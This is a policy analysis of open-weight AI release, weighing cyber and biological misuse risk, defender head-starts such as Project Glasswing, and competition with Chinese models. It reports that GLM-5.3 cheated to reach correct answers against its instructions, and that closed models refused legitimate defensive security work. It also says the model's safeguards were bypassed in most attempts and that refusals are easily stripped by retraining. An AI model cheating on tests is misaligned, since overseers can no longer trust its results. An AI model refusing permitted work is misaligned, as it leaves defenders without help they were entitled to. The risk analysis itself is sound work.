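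On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) sets out the main figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites, in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. In a second test, on open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6. The gaps are small enough to be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had scored zero on the second test, which Anthropic took as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

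An Anthropic researcher also let GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that could use them together to read files on a visitor's computer.

Others have supported the central finding. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI, in an assessment published on 17 September, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. The research group Epoch AI used the model to build an attack on Firefox that also stole files from anyone who visited a web page. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 carried out multi-stage attacks. In separate tests, it broke its instructions and got some of its correct answers by cheating. Cheating can make a score overstate a model's skill,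 so OpenAI had blocked websites containing solutions when it tested gpt-oss. However, cheating can't easily explain a working attack on a real browser.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts but did not work on the protected Claude models. This is a fair criticism of how Z.ai prepared the release, but better refusals might not have changed much. Researchers have found refusals surprisingly easy to remove by retraining, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

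GLM-5.3 probably met NTIA's three conditions for marginal risk when it came out. Similarly capable closed models were monitored or limited to vetted users, older models did much worse, and no published weights were as capable. Anthropic went further and concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do. That is a reasonable inference from the tests, but they did not measure how many criminals would use the model or what damage they would cause. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so CAISI's and Epoch AI's results are a valuable check.

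Defenders of open models have mostly disputed the size of the harm, not the test results. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an argument Lambert had made a few weeks earlier. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he had seen little public evidence that much had changed. He had concluded that if Mythos itself had become public in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

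A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which people nicknamed "Black October". At the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. He now expects a costly period in which the software industry has to change how it works, but he still distinguishes this from the failure of public infrastructure. He also points out that for an attack like the one on Firefox, the attacker needs a flaw and also has to get people to visit the page.

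The October disclosures don't show whether the release did harm, because the person who finds and discloses a flaw is often a defender who wants it fixed. Anthropic's partners, for example, had found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview. It's also hard to link an attack to GLM-5.3, because someone who runs the model on their own computer leaves no record with Z.ai. For the same reason, a month without known disasters was only weak evidence that the release was harmless.

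Supporters of openness also argue that restrictions hurt defenders. When OpenAI's systems accidentally attacked Hugging Face, closed models failed to help the company defend itself, so it turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then refused when the writer's team asked for security checks. An earlier letter, *When guardrails go wrong*, cites the Hugging Face case as a clear example of open models making defence easier. These cases are good evidence that safeguards can block legitimate work, but they do not show that defenders gain more from open models than attackers do. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help both.

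The disagreement is therefore largely about whether defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers can use them. Zhang observes that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to guard against all of them, and cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking that attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term. On the other hand, a repair protects everyone who installs it, and defenders had a head start with Mythos Preview. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is about half a year behind the best closed models, so some defenders have had better tools than anyone who relies on downloadable models.

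### Viral data in ESM3 and Evo 2

Developers of biological models have also tried to limit misuse by leaving out training data. ESM3's training data excluded viral proteins, and Evo 2's excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers feared that a model that performed well on these viruses might help someone make one more dangerous.

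The exclusions lowered the models' performance on viruses, as intended. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how changes in the genome of a human virus affect its ability to survive and reproduce. Some of the lost capability would be useful to people who develop vaccines or track new variants, so the precaution also hinders medical work. Scientists who work on other subjects lose much less.

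Later training can partly fill such gaps, so exclusion protects better against someone who uses a model as published than against a skilled person who sets out to change it.

OpenAI had less success with a milder version of this method. It cut some of the biological material in gpt-oss's training data by about half, then compared the model with o4-mini, a similar model trained without this reduction. The cut had no substantial effect on biology scores. This is compatible with the earlier result, because halving the material on a subject is very different from removing it. A language model can also pick up biology from many kinds of text, while a model trained on genetic sequences has few other ways to learn about a virus. A laboratory that relies on excluding data should measure the effect on the model's abilities, since the amount of data removed is a poor guide to it.

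Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict a small part of biological data rather than models. They propose five levels of control, with no restrictions at the lowest level, which covers the vast majority of the data. Qualified researchers could still use the most sensitive new data under supervision, and governments would lift the controls on data about a disease during a major outbreak. If the scheme kept dangerous data out of general circulation, developers could publish models with less worry about what others might add through further training. They assume that a model can acquire a dangerous ability only from data closely related to it. They acknowledge that this assumption needs more testing, and that they would have to revise the scheme if models learned the same things from ordinary data.

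### What an academic-only rule changes

An academic-only rule changes the first step of the assessment by narrowing the group of people who might misuse the model. It keeps out most casual wrongdoers, who have no university post and are unlikely to fake one. If applicants have to identify themselves, the laboratory also has a list of users to contact or investigate.

Judged by Zhang's attributes, the university biologists who keep access under an academic-only rule have much more knowledge and better equipment than members of the public, so they need less help from a model. Restricting access to academics therefore makes a tool safer if it is dangerous mainly because it helps novices, but not much safer if it extends what experts can do, since experts still have access. Careful vetting can reduce this problem.

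The rule also has little effect on what happens once files leave the laboratory. The table separates what earlier cases have shown from what is only a reasonable expectation.

| Threat | Academics download the files | Academics use a hosted model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misuse by an outsider | Less likely unless the files leak | Less likely | Expectation, from who is eligible |
| A recipient leaks the weights | Possible, and permanent | Recipients have no weights to leak | Evidence from LLaMA in 2023 |
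| Thieves steal the weights | More computers to attack | Only the provider's computers to attack | Expectation; no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025 |
| An approved user means harm | The provider can't see the use | The provider may notice and end access | Expectation |
| An excluded person uses a substitute | No protection | No protection | Evidence from BLOOM and Boltz-1 |

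The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. With 100 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent. With 1,000 it is about 86 per cent. The true chance per person is unknown and depends on how much outsiders want the model, but limiting access to a large group gives weak protection even if each member is very reliable.

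Records are of limited help in detecting misuse. A list of downloads shows who received a file but not what they did with it. Hosted access can produce a log of each request, but someone has to recognise the harmful ones. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss several tools of this kind for protecting biological data. Hidden marks in a data set could help to trace a leak, though it is difficult to make them survive editing. Software can flag unusual behaviour, such as a large download shortly before an employee leaves, but too little is known about normal use to prevent false alarms.

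They consider secure research environments more practical for the most sensitive data. Approved researchers bring their programs to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England and the United States already study patient records this way on a large scale, which is good evidence that scientists can do useful work without removing the data. Training large AI models there would need far more computing power, and the operators would have to prevent researchers from leaving with a model that had learned the dangerous material.

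## Working out whom a restriction delays

When a laboratory withholds a model, it delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. These may be the attackers the laboratory fears, but may also be people who would have used the model for defence. A government hacking unit might steal the weights, for example, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program usually has to wait until someone publishes a comparable model.

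*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns this argument into a mathematical model. Its numbers are illustrative, so it can't predict the effects of a particular release, but it shows what a laboratory needs to know before claiming that a restriction gains time.

### Three groups and their waiting times

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Well-resourced adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute. Opportunistic misusers would do harm with a tool that was easy to get, but would not go to much trouble to get it. Dispersed defenders are the many software maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect computer systems, often with little money.

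Each group gets substitutes at some rate while the laboratory withholds its model. The rate covers every route, including theft, leaks, a rival's release and distillation (training a new model on a hosted model's answers). Commey assumes the rate is constant, so the average wait is 1 divided by the rate, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−rate × t), where e is about 2.718.

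In Commey's main example, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders 0.70. Adversaries therefore wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years, so the restriction leaves defenders about four and a half months behind.

If the laboratory releases the model immediately, everyone has it from the start. By the end of the first year, some people would have found a substitute without the release, so at that point it adds value only for the rest. The last column of the table gives this added value on a scale where 1 is the full value of having the model, assuming the model is equally useful to everyone.

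| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability that release adds by year one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.61 | exp(−0.95), about 0.39 |
| Dispersed defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 | exp(−0.70), about 0.50 |
| Opportunistic misusers | Near 0 | Very long | Near 0 | Nearly 1 |

Releasing a model helps defenders more than it helps well-resourced adversaries. Commey proves that this is true at any date if adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do and the model is equally useful to both groups.

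### Why longer waits for defenders do not justify release

Release adds the most capability for opportunistic misusers, because almost none of them would have found a substitute. If a unit of capability did as much harm when used by either kind of attacker as it did good when used by defenders, release would do 0.50 units of good and 1.39 units of harm. If opportunistic misusers did only a tenth as much harm per unit, perhaps because they are less skilled, the harm would fall to 0.49 and roughly cancel the good. Nobody can recall published weights, which would then count against release.

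The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries have a rate of 2 a year and defenders 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. Release then adds about 0.68 for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders, even though defenders wait much longer for a substitute. Defenders may also find a substitute faster than adversaries, for instance if they can easily buy access to a rival's hosted model that screens out criminals. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders.

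The argument for release is stronger when an adversary already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model then takes nothing from that adversary, so the laboratory has to justify the restriction by the other misuse it prevents.

Commey's full model compares four policies: hosted or gated access, a defender-first window followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. It includes the general benefits of access, the harm, and a penalty for releasing weights, since nobody can recall them. With the main example's numbers, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scored slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. The safeguards are worth having in this model because they deter some casual misuse, even though skilled attackers can remove them.

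Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, hosted or gated access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not the probability that each policy is right. Hosted or gated access came out best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones. Someone who wanted to defend a particular policy could choose ranges that favour it.

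The amount of opportunistic misuse had an especially strong effect on the results. Hosted or gated access was the best option in 2.5 per cent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2 per cent in the highest quarter. A laboratory that studies only how quickly governments and criminal gangs could get a substitute would therefore miss one of the main reasons to restrict a model.

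### The chance that a defender-first window works

A defender-first window gives selected defenders a period with the model before the public gets it. It creates a real head start only if they put protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the chance of this as

m/(m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s) × t))

where m is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, s is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and t is the length of the window in years. The first part, m/(m + s), is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if the window never closed. The second part is the chance that one of them finishes before it does close.

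Suppose m is 2 (defenders need half a year on average), s is 0.95, and the window lasts half a year. The chance of success is then about 0.52. The chance that the adversary gets a substitute first is 0.25, and the chance that the window closes before either finishes is 0.23.

Doubling the window to a year raises the chance of success to 64 per cent, but doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 74 per cent. At the original speed, even an endless window would give only a 68 per cent chance. A long window can be of almost no use if defenders are slow and adversaries are fast. In Commey's example of a one-year window with m at 0.5 and s at 4, the chance of success is only 11 per cent.

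A very short window does little in this model either. With m at 2 and s at 0.95, a two-week window, like Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, succeeds about 7 per cent of the time.

Commey recommends tying the end of a window to concrete milestones, such as tested repairs and help for organisations that could not install them alone. A laboratory that promises only a date may have to release the model while most of the repairs are unfinished.

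### Academic-only access as a restriction that can leak

In Commey's model, the rates of independent routes to a substitute are added together. A laboratory that gives academics the weights can therefore account for the risk of a leak by adding it to the rate at which adversaries obtain a substitute.

Suppose each academic who downloads the weights has a 0.2 per cent chance a year of leaking them. With 100 recipients, leaks add about 0.2 to the adversaries' rate of 0.95 a year, and their average wait falls from about 13 months to about 10. With 1,000, leaks add about 2 and the wait falls to about 4 months. If the laboratory also hoped to give defenders half a year to prepare, the chance of success in the earlier example would fall from 0.52 to 0.50 with 100 recipients and to 0.37 with 1,000.

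The effect on the other groups depends on the kind of leak. If a spy steals a university's copy, only the spy's employer gains. If someone posts the weights publicly, as happened with LLaMA, the model also reaches opportunistic misusers, whom the restriction would otherwise have delayed the most. Law-abiding defenders may still refuse to use a leaked copy, so a public leak can help attackers while many defenders keep waiting.

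An academic-only rule gives university security researchers the model at once, and some of them find and repair important flaws. But it would delay most of the people who maintain software and protect networks, because they work for companies or public bodies, or are volunteers. A laboratory that wants to give defenders a head start should choose recipients by what they protect.

### How soon open-weight substitutes arrive

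Nobody has measured how quickly adversaries or defenders get substitutes by every route. The closest evidence is the lag between a closed model and the first open-weight model that performs as well.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, often reports the gap between open-weight and closed models in points. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives the best open-weight models in April a score of 54 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 60 for GPT-5.5, the leading closed model. A laboratory deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how much time such a gap represents.

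Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used Artificial Analysis's scores to measure how many days open-weight models were behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looked up the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on the company's Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Several earlier flagship models were about two to six months behind.

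The lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may be because developers can prepare for tests they can see, in which case public benchmarks would make substitutes look better than they are.

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and got different lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered general ability and hacking separately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested hacking both in short tasks and in attacks on simulated company networks, and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

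| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It considered the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer networks. The open-weight substitutes were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

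A model's general ability can be a poor guide to its dangerous abilities. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the comfortable American lead had collapsed. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench. The top American models averaged 76 per cent, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A laboratory worried about hacking would have been seriously mistaken to treat Kimi K3 as an adequate substitute for them because of its general scores.

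The next version was much closer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi, an open model, with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had introduced in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. On one small simulated network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, as Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and the networks had no human defenders. The result is still striking because Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi's training data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

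A lag of 4 to 7 months corresponds to a rate of roughly 1.7 to 3 a year, well above the 0.95 in Commey's example. If adversaries wait five months on average, s is 2.4 a year, and with m at 2, the half-year window's chance of success falls from 0.52 to 0.40.

The true rate for adversaries could be even higher, because a thief does not have to wait for an open-weight release. It could also be lower, because Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A laboratory that has never let the public use its model may therefore be further ahead than the lag implies. Rivals also cannot distil such a model, because they cannot query it.

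### Project Glasswing as a defender-first window

The best-documented head start for defenders began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. Less than five months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues accepted that comparable models "have now arrived".

Anthropic and about 50 partners needed less than seven weeks to find their first 10,000 serious flaws. In its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the work was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and repair them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, who had repaired 97 of the flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of how few had been repaired and, in *Anthropic’s Project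 Glasswing Update*, criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust its figures without publishing the details.

Flaws were still being found faster than they were fixed. Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws it has found in open-source software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that the record lists 37,966 findings, of which only 217 are marked as fixed. Since September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Some findings were wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a program that many other programs use to transfer data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

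The 217 fixes understate what the project achieved because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, outsiders can see only the open-source part. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly repairs a flaw in its own software, the repair does not appear in the record. The unseen part could be large, since The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws. Large companies also have staff to make repairs, so they have probably fixed a greater share of their flaws than volunteers have.

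The May figures allow a rough estimate of m for open-source software. Maintainers had repaired 6 per cent of the reported flaws in about six and a half weeks, a rate of about 0.5 a year. With s at 2.4, a typical flaw would then have about a 0.13 chance of being repaired in time during a half-year window. Maintainers had known about many of the flaws for only part of those weeks, so the true rate may have been higher, but doubling it raises the chance only to 0.24. Maintainers may also have repaired the most dangerous flaws first, in which case the window prevented more harm than these figures suggest.

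A published repair protects no one until it reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) explains that GLM-5.3 built Epoch AI's test attack on Firefox from published repairs that had not yet reached users. Defenders who use a window to publish many repairs therefore also need a fast way to install them.

There is little sign so far that attackers have used the flaws Glasswing found. VulnCheck counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, and knew of attacks using only two of those flaws. Defenders may have acted in time, or attackers may have had easier targets. Nobody can tell from these figures what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

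In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme for security professionals and created three levels of access, as Todd explains in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Wider access helps organisations that were left out, but it will not speed up repairs much if maintainers are already overwhelmed. An article in Lawfare argued that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems because they cannot keep dangerous models from bad actors. The Glasswing figures support concentrating on security. The claim about bad actors is less convincing for opportunistic misusers, because even a few months' delay may stop them from doing harm in that time.

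### Which of the model's assumptions are doubtful

Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes independently of the others. This is doubtful when the substitute is an open-weight model, because attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. They then differ mainly in how soon they can use it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3, which a state agency can afford more easily than a small hospital. When Commey extends the analysis to allow for such delays, immediate release with safeguards beats the defender-first window only if defenders can put the AI model to use sooner than attackers.

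The constant rate is also questionable. If the average wait were five months and the rate never changed, adversaries would have an 18 per cent chance of finding a substitute in the first month. But the flagship open-weight models that Raschka discusses were all at least 64 days behind. Unless someone steals the model, the first two months are probably safer than the formula implies, which improves the odds for defenders who can act that quickly.

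Commey treats a person as either having an adequate substitute or not. Kimi K3 was a partial substitute, good enough for many tasks but much worse at building attacks. A laboratory can reduce this problem by estimating access to substitutes separately for each dangerous ability.

The assumption that well-resourced adversaries can strip safeguards from open weights is much safer, because OpenAI easily removed refusals from gpt-oss. The formula for the window is too optimistic because it leaves out leaks by the selected defenders and repairs that do not work.

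Commey considers the model's ranking of the policies by general benefit its most consequential assumption. The model assumes that open weights bring more benefit than a defender-first window, and that a window brings more than hosted or gated access. Commey varied the size of these differences but never their order. Someone who thinks a well-run hosted service would benefit most people as much as downloadable weights should therefore discount the results that favour release.

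Better records would help replace the assumed rates with measured ones. Commey wants laboratories to record who receives early access, when those recipients put protection in place, and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work. Without such records, outsiders cannot tell whether early access gave recipients a real head start on protection or never protected anyone.

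## Weighing the effect on competition

A restriction is weaker when people can use a substitute instead, and that substitute is often made by a rival, which may be foreign. A company deciding whether to publish mainly compares profits, but a government also has to consider who controls a technology that its economy and armed forces rely on.

### What a company gains and loses by publishing a model

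Publishing a model most directly costs a company revenue. The only company hosting a good model can charge well above the cost of running it, but once anyone can host the same model, competition pushes the price down towards that cost. Rivals can also study the weights and build on them, which may shorten the company's lead. Hosting a model without publishing its weights protects that lead only partly, because rivals can still distil the model by training on its outputs.

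A free model attracts users who would never have signed a contract, and some of them improve it. For example, Georgi Gerganov's llama.cpp let people run LLaMA on laptops at no cost to Meta, though rivals could use the program too.

A company may also hope that others will build so many products around its model that switching to another would be difficult. Alibaba's chief executive had this in mind when he compared Qwen to Android. So far there is little sign that users of open models are locked in this way. Replacing one language model with another usually takes much less work than replacing a phone's operating system, and in Dunivin's count of scientific papers, Llama's share fell by more than a quarter between 2025 and 2026.

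Publishing a model also puts pressure on rivals' prices. This makes most sense for a company that sells a complement, which is something people need in order to use the model. For example, a free model that needs many processors brings customers to a company that rents out computers. As Fried points out in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (2026), Amazon can give a model away and still earn money from running it, which is an advantage over companies that sell only models.

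Suppose a laboratory earns $100 million a year from a hosted model and expects this to fall to $40 million if it publishes the weights. Publishing then pays only if it brings in more than $60 million a year elsewhere, for instance from computer rental or support contracts. If a rival's open model has already cut the hosted income to $50 million, publishing needs to bring in only $10 million. This is one reason companies publish their second-best models more readily than their best.

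China's shortage of computing power gives its developers another reason to publish model weights. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that open weights shift the cost of running a model to the countries that use it. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, add that Chinese chipmakers can design their chips around open models.

### Academic-only release as a commercial device

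An academic-only licence can let a company charge customers who are able to pay and still benefit from academic use. University scientists seldom have large budgets for models, but they test them, find new uses for them and advertise them to industry through their papers.

Suppose 1,000 university groups would use a protein model but could pay nothing, and 20 drug companies would each pay $1 million a year. If the developer charges everyone, it earns $20 million but loses the university groups. If it makes the model free for everyone, it keeps the university groups but may lose most of the $20 million. An academic-only licence could let it give the model to the universities for free and still charge the companies.

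Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3 worked this way, as did DuPont's agreement on Cre-lox mice.

The arrangement stops working when the excluded customers can get a substitute, as the drug companies did by supporting OpenFold3. Businesses also can't build products around a model they may not use, so an academic licence does little to create an industry standard or lower rivals' prices. A laboratory that adopts such a licence for safety reasons should expect scepticism, because a licence designed to protect sales would exclude the same people.

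### Ergo's price and coding results

Amazon released Ergo after a year without a new model of its own. The company charges $1 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the hosted model and $3 per million tokens the model produces. On Amazon's private coding test, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), that made it about 3.5 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. The table gives the scores that Amazon published for Ergo, Opus 5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

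| Test | Ergo (American, open-weight) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) | Opus 5.5 (American, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private coding test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| DeepSWE, public software engineering tasks | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, public coding tasks | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA, public test of professional work | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 |

Outside testers produced all the AutomationBench-AA scores and Opus 5.5's Terminal-Bench score, and Amazon produced the rest. Amazon's private test uses tasks it chose from its own businesses. Amazon kept the test data out of Ergo's training, but this is the only test in the table on which Ergo beat Kimi.

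The cost per attempt can be misleading because a customer also pays for failed attempts. If a customer repeats each task until an attempt succeeds, and every attempt has the same chance of success, a successful result costs about $2.16 with Ergo, $2.70 with Kimi and $16 with Opus 5.5. Ergo is still the cheapest of the three if a computer can check the results automatically.

The Rundown AI advises customers to count the cost of human review too. If an engineer has to check every attempt, and each check costs more than about $40 (24 minutes at $100 an hour), Opus 5.5 becomes cheaper than Ergo because it fails less often. Open models therefore put the most pressure on closed models' prices in work that is easy to check, and closed laboratories can keep charging more where mistakes are expensive to find.

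The hosting clause in Ergo's licence gives Amazon some control over who can undercut its price. Amazon's fastest advertised speeds also depend on its own chips, so a customer who runs Ergo elsewhere may find it slower.

Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud business, told Fried that the market lacked a capable open-weight model from a trusted American organisation. Wood had a commercial interest in this claim because he was selling such a model, but Amazon's results support what he said about capability. On the private coding test, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 28.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 4.1.

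### Whether restriction sends users to foreign models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish open models. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Washington now sees advanced open-weight models as geostrategically valuable, because developers around the world will build on whichever good models they can download. On this reasoning, if American companies don't supply those models, Chinese companies will, and China will gain influence over the tools and standards built around them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) both warn that the United States could cede leadership in open models this way.

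There is good evidence that China leads in supplying open-weight models. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, observed in the summer of 2026 that the strongest ones had come from Chinese laboratories since 2025. In a comparison by Amazon, which had no reason to favor the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, that model had the best score of any open-weight model on eight of the nine public tests.

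There is less evidence about who uses these models. Dunivin's study of scientific papers found that those with no visible link to China used other countries' open-weight models about twice as often as Chinese ones. This conflicts with the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI, though businesses may behave differently from researchers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) urged governments to find out how people use the models before making policy.

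Price and availability may matter more to users than a model's country of origin. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency. If that is right, a cheap, downloadable American model might win many of them back.

An American restriction in June 2026 gave some idea of how competitors respond. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, though it lifted the order within weeks. Lawfare reports that the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model any company could download and run without worrying about borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its own model as free of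 export-control risk.

Lawfare calls these announcements deliberate responses to the order. The marketing surely was a response, but training a model like GLM-5.2 takes longer than a day, so Z.ai must have been close to releasing it anyway. The announcements show that competitors saw an opportunity, but not how many customers they won.

The same caution applies to a US programme that promotes exports of American chips, models and software as a package. IAPP cites a Politico report that the response to the programme was underwhelming and that executives thought the Anthropic order might have weakened the sales pitch. These executives know their customers, but they also have a commercial interest in fewer export controls.

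The long-term effect can only be forecast so far. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to leading American ones, "at least on the margin", but the size of that margin is not yet known.

A single laboratory's decision affects competition less than a national policy does. If an American laboratory withholds a model, the people who would have used it turn to a Chinese one only if no other American model suits them equally well. The risk of losing users to Chinese models was a stronger argument for publishing a good coding model before Ergo's release than it is now.

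### Whether openness gives rivals a capability for nothing

Others worry that American companies will pay for advances that China then uses for free (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). Once an American laboratory publishes a model's weights, a rival government can use the model in its army or intelligence services, and rival companies can improve it without paying to train their own from scratch.

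How much a rival gains from a published model depends on the models it already has. Ergo probably gives Chinese developers little new coding ability, since they already have Kimi K3.1 Pro. Publishing Claude Fable 5.2 would give them much more, because that model scored over five times as high as Kimi on Amazon's test of very long tasks. The argument for restriction is therefore much stronger for the leading closed models than for those a step behind.

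Keeping weights private doesn't fully protect research either. The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot in late July 2026 of stealing Anthropic's AI. If the accusation is true, Moonshot benefited from American research even though Anthropic keeps its weights private.

### The dispute between Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei

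The two sides argued publicly in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Within a day, Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking of models that build websites. Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published on 24 July by 25 companies and other organisations, opposed banning open weights. The signatories argued that open models increase competition among model developers and in cloud computing, chips and applications, and protect customers from being locked into one provider. They accepted that developers lose control of published weights, but thought defenders needed models as capable as those attackers use. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter on X. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta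 back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed.

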